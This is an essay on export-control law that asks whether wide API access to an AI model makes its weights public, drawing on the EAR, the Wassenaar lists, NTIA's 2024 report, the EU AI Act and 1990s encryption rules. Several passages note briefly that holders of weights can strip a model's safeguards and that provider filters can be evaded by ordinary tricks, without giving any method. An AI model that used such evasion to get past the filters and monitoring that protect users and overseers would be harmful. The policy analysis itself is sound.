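# Whether wide API access to an AI model counts as public availability of its weights

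## Weights, API access and three questions about availability

Laws that restrict the spread of a technology usually do not cover what the public can already get. It is fairly easy to tell whether the public can get a machine part or a technical manual. An AI model is harder to classify, because its developer can let hundreds of millions of people use it over the internet without giving any of them a copy. Whether such a model counts as "available" matters most in export control, the branch of law that decides what companies may send abroad and to whom.

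### What weights are

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection between two units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and when the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

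Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The weights are therefore much cheaper to copy than to produce. NTIA (2024), the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, concluded that a person who has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch and can more easily adapt it to other goals or remove its safeguards. That person still needs software that matches the network's design and enough computing power to run the model, but can buy the computing power from a cloud company.

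Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the think tank CNAS, pointed out that nobody can recall released weights if a worrying ability is discovered later.

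### What happens in an API call

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. A customer's program sends the AI company a message containing an account key, the name of a model and some text, called the prompt. The company's computers check the account, run the model on the prompt and send back the answer. They may also screen the prompt, the answer or both. A chat app works in much the same way but gives the user a window to type in. The weights stay on the company's side throughout. As the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes, the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

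Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use freely. Three of the seven let people use a model without getting its weights: a company's own app, an API, and an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. "API access", in the broad sense, covers all three.

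The provider keeps the weights file and can also keep records of how the model is used. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by default holds logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Customers can have their content left out if OpenAI approves, but OpenAI reserves the right to end that arrangement for a particular customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. The provider can also filter inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues judge such filters versatile and often effective, but imperfect against people who try to evade them.

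A provider that offers a model through an API can cut users off. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The figure is evidence of how often Anthropic uses this power, but not of how well it works, since a banned user may try again under another name. A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone at once, which a developer can't do after other people have downloaded the weights. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US export-control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

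### Why export controls spare what is already public

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US controls on items with both civil and military uses, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The purposes Congress set out in the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* include restricting items that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and hindering the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Under the same statute, the government is to use controls only to the extent necessary.

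One reason to exempt items that people can already get is that controlling them is futile. If a buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, refusing a licence loses the seller a sale without keeping the goods from the buyer. American officials saw this soon after the Second World War, and in 1949 the US and its allies set up a joint committee, CoCom, so that they would all withhold the same goods. The statute still reflects this idea, stating that controls one country applies alone to items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective.

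The other reason is the free circulation of information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the EAR generally do not cover technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The *Harvard Law Review* essay traces this exclusion to First Amendment values.

These reasons usually lead to the same result, but they depend on different facts. Futility depends on what the buyer could do without the export, so a good enough substitute can establish it. The free-information reason applies to a particular text or program that people already read and share, so it doesn't cover a secret file, even if many people have seen what the file can produce.

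An availability test is a legal rule that lifts or withholds a restriction according to what people can already obtain. It can take two forms. An item test depends on whether people can obtain the thing itself, which for an AI model means the weights. A capability test depends on whether people can obtain what the thing does, by any means. For most of the history of export control the difference hardly mattered, because using a machine tool required someone to have one. With API access, a model can pass the capability test because hundreds of millions of people can use it, yet fail the item test because they can't obtain its weights.

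In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requested public comment on open weights in a Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA called "wide availability" of weights a term "without clear definition or consensus". It asked whether a certain level of distribution should define the term, and suggested 10,000 entities, 1 million entities or open publication. All three are item tests with different thresholds. They count holders of the weights, so a model with a billion API users and no outside holders would have a count of zero. NTIA also asked whether web apps, APIs and local copies of an open model carry different risks and benefits. That question comes closer to the concern behind a capability test, since it is about how people get access to a model's abilities.

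### Two invented models

Suppose an American company serves Model M by API to 200 million accounts in many countries and has never released its weights. Another American company owns Model N, which is slightly weaker and also closed-weight, and wants to send its weights to a customer abroad or post them online for everyone. Suppose too that a licence requirement covers weights of this class. This requirement is also hypothetical. In May 2025, BIS rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes.

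Somebody who asks whether M is "available" could mean any of three things.

The question of status is whether wide API access makes M's own weights public, so that the law no longer restricts them. Under an item test, it plainly does not, because M has 200 million accounts but no outside holders of its weights, and doubling the accounts would not change that. Under a capability test, the answer is closer to yes, because almost anyone can sign up and use M. But a yes would, oddly, let M's owner send the weights file to any buyer without a licence because it had sold many subscriptions. The government's control over the weights would weaken as the service sold better. N's weights are not public, and M's popularity cannot make them so, because they are different weights.

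The baseline question is whether M counts as existing availability when the government decides about N. Here the government already has power over N's weights and must decide how to use it. N's owner will argue that refusal is pointless because foreigners can already use something better. People in policy debates usually call this the marginal risk argument. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools.

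In the report that followed its request for comment, NTIA adopted a three-part test for marginal risk, and a risk counts only if it passes all three parts. First, the risk must be greater with released weights than with closed ones. Second, it must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models. Third, it must go beyond what weights already in circulation make possible. If any subscriber to M could commit a certain fraud just as well as a holder of N's weights, the fraud fails the first part. N's owner cannot cite M under the third part, because M's weights are not in circulation. A harm that depends on altering N, or on running it where no provider can monitor it, still counts unless some open-weight model or other tool already permits it.

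So the baseline question, unlike the status question, can be answered by degrees and separately for each harm. NTIA also warned, alongside its test, that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another. A further difficulty is that baselines change. If N's owner publishes it, the next applicant can cite N as part of the baseline, and Bengio and colleagues caution that releases which each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a large amount.

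The question of jurisdiction is whether M's owner exports anything when a user in another country sends a prompt and reads the reply. Export law developed around things that cross borders. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes how the leading American models typically stay on servers in the United States while customers use them from other countries. If this access is an export, M's owner may need licences for its foreign customers. If it is not, the government can control M's file under export law but not M's service. The question doesn't arise for N, because its owner wants to send the weights themselves across a border, which is an export in the ordinary sense.

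### How the answers come apart

A person could hold that M's weights are secret and that M's service is not an export, and still think M is a good reason to grant N's owner its licence. Someone else could accept the first two points but reject the third, because the customer abroad would get a file that it could alter and keep.

A change in the facts can also change some of the answers and not others. Suppose the government treats access as an export and makes M's owner shut out every foreign user. The status of M's weights does not change. But N's owner loses its best argument because foreigners can no longer use M, and the decision that caused this was about jurisdiction and did not involve N. A baseline of API access lasts only as long as the provider and its government allow, but if N's owner had already published N's weights, no comparable order could have taken them back from the people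 who had downloaded them.

Or suppose that a thief posts M's weights online and thousands of people copy them. M now counts in N's favour on an item test as well as a capability test. The leak does not settle whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export, and it raises a new question about whether a leak counts as publication under the law.

Each side has an incentive to change tests between questions. A government that wants to restrict M's service will stress that foreign users obtain M's capability. If M's owner replies that the whole world has then obtained it, the government will stress that nobody has the weights. Companies can make the opposite switch. The *Harvard Law Review* essay takes both positions. It suggests that the exclusion for widely disseminated software gives Anthropic "a plausible out", and it also argues that a user who only receives answers has not received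 the model. A lawyer may plead both, one in case the other fails, but they are in tension, because if users receive none of the software, it is hard to see what the company has disseminated to them.

Using different tests for the three questions can be justified. The rule on published software protects the circulation of information, a licensing decision depends on a forecast of what an export will do, and the reach of the word "export" depends on what Congress and BIS wrote. A mixed set of answers can therefore be right, but it needs a reason for the mixture. In practice, the first question is whether M's weights already count as published, because if they do, there is nothing left to license.

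## What "published" and "widely available" mean

Under the export rules now in force, wide API access does not make a model's weights public. The American and international definitions both depend on whether people can obtain an item and pass it on, and API users receive only the model's answers. It is harder to classify the answers themselves, or weights that are available only under certain conditions or only because someone stole them.

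### The American definition

Under the scope rule on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. Items not on the agency's control list are still covered, under the label EAR99, though they face far fewer licence requirements. Model M's weights are therefore subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The scope rule has several exclusions for information and software, including the results of fundamental research, material taught in catalogue courses and the contents of patents. The one that might cover M's weights is the exclusion for anything "published".

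The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, defines "published" in *§ 734.7 Published*. Material is published if it is unclassified "technology" or "software" that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination.

Weights do not fit neatly into the EAR's definition of either software or technology. Software means programs, and technology means, roughly, the information people need to develop, make or use an item. Weights do nothing until a program runs them. The AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, would have listed the weights of the most advanced closed models as technology. The choice of category does not affect whether weights count as "published", because technology and software face the same test. It matters more for API outputs. Under a note to the scope rule, information that is not "technology" is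 generally outside the EAR, so a sonnet or a lease summary does not need the exclusion for published material. The exclusion matters only when a model gives, say, working instructions for producing a controlled machine part.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that put the definition in roughly its present form, "unclassified" means that the government has not classified the information for national security. Commercial weights normally meet this condition, however closely the company guards them, so the word rarely helps decide whether they are published.

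M's weights are not available to the public, since nobody outside the company can get them. Access to M doesn't meet the definition's example of "subscriptions available without restriction to any individual", even though almost anyone can open an account. Under that example, subscribers must be able to obtain "the published information", and M's subscribers obtain only answers. Most of the other examples also give the public the information itself: libraries that are open to the public, unlimited distribution at an open conference, and posting on a public website. The exception is a manuscript or dataset that an author submits for publication, which counts as published before the public sees it if the author intends it to be public once accepted. This exception doesn't cover M's weights, because M's owner doesn't intend to make them public.

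The weights also fail the further dissemination condition, because the company keeps them secret and no user has a copy to pass on. The Harvard Law Review essay's suggestion that the exclusion offers Anthropic "a plausible out" therefore has little support in the text as an argument about weights.

It is harder to decide whether M's outputs are published than whether its weights are. Suppose a foreign engineer asks M how to correct a fault in a controlled machine tool, and M gives a good answer. If the answer repeats what is in a public manual, the information was already published. If the engineer posts it on an open forum, it becomes published then. Otherwise, the case for "published" rests on the subscription example, since any individual could subscribe, ask the same question and get much the same answer. But the definition covers material that "has been made available to the public",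 and an answer M composes for one customer did not exist until that customer asked. The second argument seems better, since few people would call a private reply a publication, but it is hard to be sure because BIS seems to have written the example with journals in mind. Even if an output is published, that does not make the weights that produced it published.

The history of the definition doesn't help M either. Before 2016, the technology or software itself still had to be accessible, although the test, "generally accessible to the interested public in any form", seems more favorable to an API. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the new wording as a simpler structure with the same scope. People who commented on the draft were more worried about Internet posting. One called it a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the posting brief. Another warned of intentional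 abuse, and a third observed that a company could apparently end the control on a technology just by releasing it. The agency confirmed that published material is outside the EAR. It set no minimum audience or time online.

If BIS controlled weights of Model N's class, N's owner would need a licence to send the file to one customer abroad, but on this reading it could post the file for the whole world without one. This makes no sense as a way of limiting risk. It makes more sense as a way of protecting the circulation of information, which is one of the reasons for the exclusion.

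BIS has made exceptions to this principle before. It keeps some published encryption software under the EAR, and in 2020 it added an exception for files for making guns. Under the current eCFR text, a file that is ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm's frame or receiver stays under the EAR even if someone has posted it online. People can use these files, like weights, without understanding them. As of August 2026, the definition had no similar exception for weights, so a developer that posts them openly takes them outside the EAR.

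### The international definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty states to control the same military and dual-use items, each under its own law. Its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) uses the term "in the public domain" instead of "published", for technology or software that has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS described its own definition as substantially the same, but the Wassenaar definition has no list of examples and omits the words "to the public". Read literally, it would therefore put weights in the public domain if a developer gave them to a single partner with full freedom to share them. Even on this reading, M's weights are not in the public domain, because its owner has given them to nobody.

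Copyright alone does not disqualify material under either definition. BIS also disregards ordinary property rights in the physical medium. A book's contents are still published even if a bookshop owns the paper and an author owns the text.

The Wassenaar list also exempts retail software that is "generally available to the public", and M comes closer to meeting this exemption. To qualify, software must be sold from stock at retail without restriction, whether over the counter or by mail, telephone or electronic sale, and the user must be able to install it without substantial further support from the supplier. The exemption does not require that buyers be allowed to pass the software on, so an ordinary commercial program with a no-copying licence can qualify.

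M's customers can't install M, although a subscription to it resembles an electronic retail sale. They may install a chat app, which sends their text to a model running elsewhere. So the retail exemption might cover the app, but it would not cover the weights behind it. The exemption also applies only to software, so it can't cover weights if they are technology, and it excludes encryption and other information-security software. The states have amended the lists since 2022, most recently in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. Changes can take effect on different dates in different states.

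### Borderline cases

M is an easy case under these definitions because nobody outside the company has its weights. Other ways of distributing a model give outsiders the weights or something close to them. The last column below gives the most natural reading of the EAR text, not rulings by BIS.

| How the developer or someone else distributes the model | Who can get the weights | Can they pass them on? | "Published" under the EAR? |
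|---|---|---|---|
| Free download, permissive licence | Anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Download after automatic sign-up | Anyone who signs up | Depends on the terms | Probably, if the terms allow sharing |
| Download after individual approval | Approved applicants | Usually not | No |
| Open download, research-only licence | Anyone | Depends on the terms | Unclear |
| Leak onto the open internet | Anyone who finds a copy | In practice yes, lawfully perhaps not | Unclear |
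| Weights locked inside a device | Buyers, in a form they cannot read | Only along with the device | Probably not |
| API open to anyone | Nobody outside the provider | No | No |

Even a free download usually comes with a licence. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes licences that limit use or redistribution, sometimes with ethical guidelines attached, and notes that they can be hard to enforce. The EAR text concerns only limits on dissemination. A term that forbids using the model to design weapons limits what a holder may do with the file, not whom they may give it to, so by itself it should not stop the weights from counting as published.

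A sign-up form, or "gate", can be a formality or a real barrier. A gate that admits everyone who enters a name and accepts the terms resembles a subscription open to any individual. BIS treats university libraries as open to the public, though many require visitors to register. A gate that turns away residents of certain countries is harder to reconcile with the phrase "without restriction to any individual". If a person reads and decides on each application, the weights are not available to the public in any normal sense. Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments* describes such an arrangement, in which an independent organisation grants access for specific, well-motivated research projects. Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, favours such gates because they can admit many different kinds of users without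 admitting a huge number.

Research-only licences raise the most difficult question about the text. Hugging Face gives Cohere's Command-R as an example of a research-only release. If such a licence lets researchers repost the weights, the weights look published with a condition on use. If it forbids reposting, that looks like a restriction on dissemination. But the licensor can answer that copyright also forbids copying an ordinary novel, and the novel is still published because copyright is not one of the restrictions that count. This argument may depend on whether copyright protects weights, which lawyers dispute because a training algorithm produced the numbers and no human author chose them. If copyright does not protect them, the ban on reposting rests on contract alone, and the exception for copyright does not help the licensor.

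Some research models could fall outside the EAR under the separate exclusion for fundamental research, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. A university project might qualify, but a company that withholds its results for commercial reasons would have difficulty doing so.

Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had leaked them on a file-sharing network. It is unclear whether such a leak counts as publication under the EAR. The definition does not specify who must make the material available, and someone who leaks weights attaches no conditions to them. When a commenter raised postings by someone other than the rightful owner, BIS agreed that the definition did not appear to address them and left them to other laws. The State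 Department, which controls military items under separate regulations, had proposed in 2015 that material released without government authorisation should not count as public, but BIS did not adopt an equivalent rule.

"Published" can be read in two ways when weights are stolen. Under the first reading, the weights are published as soon as the public can download and share them, and the owner's remedies lie in trade-secret and computer-crime law. Under the second, the owner's rights count as restrictions on dissemination, so stolen weights stay under export control however many copies exist. The first reading fits the text better and avoids a control that nobody could enforce, but it would let a thief end an export control by uploading a file. Under either reading, if a foreign intelligence service steals M's weights and keeps them to itself, they are not published, although the government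 may regard that as worse than a public leak.

People can have a model's weights without being able to read them if the model is locked inside a device. If anyone can buy a phone that contains an encrypted copy of a small model, each buyer physically has the weights and can resell the phone. But the buyer can't extract the weights or send them to a friend, so under the EAR they are probably unpublished. The Wassenaar retail exemption might give a different result if the states treated weights as software, because it requires only that people can buy and install the product. If the same software were sold as an app that ran on the phone without connecting to a server, there would be a good argument that it was "generally available", even though its weights remained unreadable. The result of an item test can therefore depend on whether "obtain" means to get a working copy or to get one that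 can be opened and shared.

### NTIA's search for a threshold

BIS applied the term "published" to manuals and programs long before AI models became a concern. "Widely available" entered the debate in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order directed NTIA to report on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA's Federal Register notice suggested thresholds of 10,000 entities, 1 million entities or open publication, and drew 332 comments.

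The number of holders is a poor measure of what the thresholds were meant to capture. A developer still has some control over where a model goes next if 10,000 companies hold it under confidentiality agreements that they honor, but has none if fifty strangers have downloaded it from a file-sharing network. "Open publication" is a better test because it depends on whether anyone can get the file, not on how many people already have it. It is also the closest of the three suggestions to "published" in the EAR.

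NTIA's other question, about the risks and benefits of different forms of access, concerned only open models. This matters because many people use open-weight models through someone else's API, since they have no computer that could run them. A model that anyone may download can still reach most of its users as a hosted service.

In its reply, Hugging Face stressed that "open" and "widely available" are separate ideas. It also distinguished availability from accessibility, since people may lack the equipment or skill to run weights that anyone may download. It argued that, for uses that need no special customisation, a managed API with large computing resources "greatly increases the scale of availability" whether or not anyone can get the weights. It offered no number of its own. It warned that APIs can also widen availability to malicious users, and that the scale of a controlled service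 can make its risks larger than those of an open model.

Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because it runs a platform for sharing models, and the argument makes closed services look less safe by comparison. The factual point is still sound, since the number of people who can use a model at short notice depends more on who hosts it than on who may download it. But this is a claim about the availability of the model, and NTIA's task concerned the availability of the weights. Hugging Face deliberately separated the two to avoid confusing the risks of the technology with the risks of a method of release. Its comment is a good reason to count M when estimating what people can already do, but not a reason to call M's weights public.

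It also suggested that open weights can be riskier than API access if the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer, if software can easily recognise the malicious content, and if the provider's safeguards withstand basic evasion. If ordinary tricks get past the provider's filters, withholding the weights gives little protection, at least against someone who only wants the model's answers.

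Other commenters were less interested in a threshold. SIIA, a trade association of roughly 375 software and information companies, treated openness as a gradient in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), with much the same levels of access as Bengio and colleagues list. It argued that a binary choice between open and closed would not give useful guidance, and asked NTIA to weigh the risks, benefits and governance of particular models. This is reasonable policy advice, but it evades the question about distribution levels. An exclusion from a licensing regime needs a cut-off at some point, because exporters have to know whether they need a licence.

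In the CNAS response, Caleb Withers mostly wrote of "downloadable" models. This term draws the line at the download, where the developer loses control. Withers gave the example of the French company Mistral, which had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but offered Mistral Large only through online interfaces and APIs. Withers described this as limiting access. Withers conceded that consumer hardware cannot practically run or fine-tune the largest models, which is close to Hugging Face's point about accessibility. But well-funded companies and governments do not depend on consumer hardware, and export controls are largely about such buyers.

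### What NTIA decided, and what became of it

NTIA's July 2024 report defines widely available weights without a numerical threshold. A model qualifies if somebody has released its weights openly to the public, by letting users download them from the Internet "or through other mechanisms". The rest of the report shows that these other mechanisms do not include APIs. NTIA wrote that developers use web interfaces and APIs when they keep the weights guarded, and that users of such services cannot directly access the weights. Its example of distribution outside the usual websites was Mistral's release of Mixtral 8x7b by BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

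NTIA nevertheless proposed treating the abilities of leading closed models as "leading indicators" of what open weights would later make possible, because it expected open models to match those abilities within months or years. On this view, M helps the government predict what kind of weights people may be able to download in a year or two, but its popularity does not make its own weights available now.

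NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended no limits "at this time" and said the government should instead collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks grew. The restrictions it considered included limits on API access, export controls on weights, and bans on distributing weights, so it treated API access and weights as separate things to regulate.

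The report never bound BIS, which can define its own terms, and President Trump revoked the Biden order that was its political basis in January 2025. A further order that month, Executive Order 14179, told officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the revoked order, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The administration released its own AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The plan has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, it gives NTIA the job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt such models. NTIA had earlier recommended monitoring open weights for danger, and neither that task nor the new one required it to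 decide whether a popular API makes a model available.

### One statute, two tests

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts API access as availability for one purpose but not for another. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing so. If M's owner sells API access to customers in France, M is on the EU market even if its weights never leave Virginia.

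Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open-source models from two of those duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators and supplying information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also make the parameters, including the weights, publicly available, along with information on the model's architecture and use. M cannot qualify because its weights are not publicly available, no matter how many Europeans subscribe to it.

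The AI Act can consistently treat API access as placing a model on the market but not as open release, because the two rules have different purposes. A model can affect people in the EU just as much through an API as through a download, so a law about effects on the market has good reason to cover both. The exemption from documentation makes sense only if outsiders can examine the model, and API users can't do this in the same way. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 keep this distinction. Under them, an API is a way of placing a model on the market, and models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use do not qualify for the exemption. A research-only release could therefore be published under the EAR, on one reading, and still not be open enough for the AI Act's exemption.

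The exemption excludes models with "systemic risk", even if their weights are publicly available. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If M is above that threshold, posting its weights publicly under the most permissive licence would make them "published" under the EAR, but its owner would still have to provide the documentation the EU requires.

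## How encryption rules treated products, source code and services

American export officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Ordinary software had begun to include strong encryption, and the government worried that people abroad would use it to hide information from American intelligence agencies and police. The resulting rules treated finished products, source code and service providers separately, and for almost five years they included a capability test. They are probably the closest American precedent for deciding when powerful software has become too common to restrict, though they do not cover model weights, which do not encrypt anything.

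### Controlled for what it does

President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the State Department's list of military items to the EAR. Clinton told officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value it might have, and therefore not to treat it as "technology" under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, as in force in February 2025, still gave this explanation.

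The "functional capacity" reasoning let the government regulate source code as a working device even if it was also a text. On this reasoning, a textbook on encryption teaches its reader something, while an encryption program hides a person's messages whether or not that person understands it. Source code, the human-readable text from which programmers build a program, can do both. American courts were considering whether the First Amendment protects source code as speech, and in April 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that it does.

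Under *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, later renamed BIS), encryption software on the control list remained subject to the EAR even after publication. This makes sense if the software is controlled for its function, because a program encrypts just as well after publication. The free circulation of information is then a weak reason to exempt public software, and the remaining reason is that controlling software people can already get is futile.

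Clinton's 1996 order controlled encryption software for what it does, but did not require the government to lift the control when foreigners could get the same function elsewhere. The order stated that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and it set aside the usual rules on foreign availability for encryption. The commerce secretary could consider comparable products but did not have to. The functional argument therefore only tightened the controls in 1996, since neither publication nor a foreign substitute entitled an exporter to relief.

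The functional argument suits weights better than it suits source code. A programmer can learn a method by reading source code. Researchers do study weights to find out how models work, but nobody learns much by reading a hundred billion numbers. If BIS controlled weights and wrote a similar note for them, N's owner could no longer avoid the control by posting N online. The note wouldn't change M's status, because it would remove an exemption based on publication without creating one based on use. But it would make M more relevant to a decision about N. If the government restricts N because of what N can do, N's owner can reasonably point out that M already does it for anyone with an account. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on a further rule, like the one BXA wrote for encryption in 2000.

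### Retail products

On 14 January 2000, BXA began letting companies export encryption products of any strength to private customers in most of the world, after a technical review. It still excluded seven countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless BXA had classified the product as "retail". Companies could sell retail products to any customer outside the seven countries.

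*Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), the official guide to the rules, justified the category by saying that some products reached buyers through so many channels that it was "impossible, in practical terms, to control who the end-user may be". This is the futility argument, which depends on copies being in circulation.

To count as retail, a product had to be generally available to the public by at least one of three routes. Independent shops sold it in physical form, or its maker had designed it specifically for individual consumers, or sellers supplied it in large volume and without restriction by mail, telephone or electronic sale. It also had to meet four conditions about the product itself:

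- Users could not easily change its cryptography.
- They did not need substantial support to install and use it.
- The maker had not customised its cryptography for a particular customer.
- It was not network infrastructure, such as a high-end router for large volumes of traffic.

"Large volume" had no fixed number. The guide suggested that makers produced most qualifying products in the thousands of units per month, and officials would also look at sales projections for new products. The criteria did not include the length of the encryption key, the usual measure of strength, so a very strong product could qualify because it was common. M's 200 million accounts would likewise count in its favour, however capable M was, if an account counted as a unit. BXA never had to decide whether an account was a unit, because it counted products that customers received.

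### The equivalence clause

The rule also treated encryption products and network-based applications as retail if they had "functionality equivalent to other encryption products classified as retail." This capability test eased the restriction on one item because people could already get the same function from another.

Suppose a company sold an e-mail encryption program only by negotiated contract, to a few hundred large firms a year. The program failed the test of general availability because no shop stocked it and it was neither a consumer product nor a high-volume one. But if BXA had already classified as retail a shop-bought program that did the same job, the company could ask for the same classification and then sell to a foreign ministry without a licence. As the rule was worded, the company did not have to show that its own program met the other retail conditions. The rule expressly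 applied those conditions to its list of typical retail products but not to equivalent products, which the guide described as a separate set.

Under the guide, officials would compare products' overall functionality, not only their security features. It did not matter whether the encryption came as a standalone program or as part of something larger. A home-office router and a telephone company's switch might use the same cipher, but they would not be equivalent, because the switch could protect a whole city's traffic.

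The clause was narrower than a rule allowing the export of anything people could get elsewhere. The comparison had to be with a product that BXA itself had classified as retail, so a rival program on sale in Germany was not enough. BXA made the comparison after a review, and exporters could not declare their own products equivalent. A successful applicant got an exception from licensing, but the product remained subject to the EAR and barred from the seven countries. In the terms used for M and N, the clause addressed the baseline question, not the question of status. Officials could treat one product's availability as a reason to release another without considering either one published.

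BXA's rule did not define "network-based applications", but the phrase probably meant software that a company delivered to a customer and that then worked across a network, rather than a hosted service such as an API. The phrase appeared in an exception for exporting commodities, software and components, and the nearest examples in the rule were client-server programs, in which a customer's computer exchanges data with a server. The clause is good evidence that officials could apply a capability test, but it does little to show that they thought of a hosted service as a product.

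Suppose BIS wrote the same clause for AI models and classified M's service as retail. N's owner would argue that N's weights are equivalent because N answers the same questions slightly less well. The owner could add that, under the guide, the form in which a function was supplied did not matter. But standalone and built-in encryption both gave the buyer a working copy. M's subscribers have no copy, while a holder of N's weights can alter N and run it unmonitored. If officials compare everything each product lets its user do, N's weights are not equivalent to M's service, but N offered through an API would be.

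If the retail product were instead an open-weight model about as capable as N, N's weights would be equivalent to it. M's service might also be equivalent if the models' abilities were close enough, because an API lets users do less with a model than its weights would. A test of overall function therefore makes it much easier to justify a service by the availability of weights than to justify weights by the availability of a service.

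The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) widened the clause so that a product could also qualify by matching a mass-market product. The bureau's *Encryption Export and Reexport Controls Revisions* (2004) replaced the clause with a closed list of sensitive items that private customers could receive but most foreign governments could not. Nearly everything else could go to both. The agency explained that this ended the need to consider "retail" status or equivalent functionality, and that it would help readers distinguish this procedure from the one for mass-market goods.

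Judging from that explanation, the capability test seems to have been more trouble than it was worth, and there is no suggestion that it had let through something dangerous. An exporter can check its product against a list, but to prove equivalence it has to know how officials classified a competitor's product and guess how they will compare the two. Equivalence would be harder to prove for AI models, since two models can score alike on general tests and differ greatly in, say, how well they answer virology questions.

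### The mass-market conditions

Encryption rules also had a "mass market" category, which still exists. Its conditions come from the Cryptography Note, which the United States copied from the Wassenaar list into its own. Mass-market items are freed from more controls than retail products were. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, a mass-market item leaves the special encryption and national-security controls once its maker or BIS has classified it. If the item is software that the public can get freely, it can then leave the EAR altogether. BIS guidance gives the example of a free phone app. M's owner could use this route for a free chat app that encrypts its users' messages, but releasing the app would have no effect on the weights on the company's servers.

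No mass-market rule exists for AI models. To see how one might work, suppose BIS applied the same conditions to M's service and to a set of downloadable weights.

To count as generally available, an item must be offered from stock at retail, as under the Wassenaar exemption for ordinary software. M's owner sells use of M and has no stock of copies. Freely downloadable weights come closer to meeting this test. They are not strictly "sold", but BIS accepts free apps, so price should not matter. Weights that a developer gives only to approved applicants would fail.

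An explanatory note in the current Wassenaar text adds that the item must interest a wide range of individuals and businesses, and that buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. M easily meets these conditions, as its owner publishes prices and documentation. A popular open-weight model meets them too. A specialised model for designing proteins might not, even if anyone could download it.

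This condition requires that users cannot easily change the product's cryptography. For a model, it would have to refer to abilities instead. M mostly meets it because its owner keeps the weights, though a fine-tuning service would weaken the case. Downloadable weights don't meet it because anyone with modest skill can retrain them.

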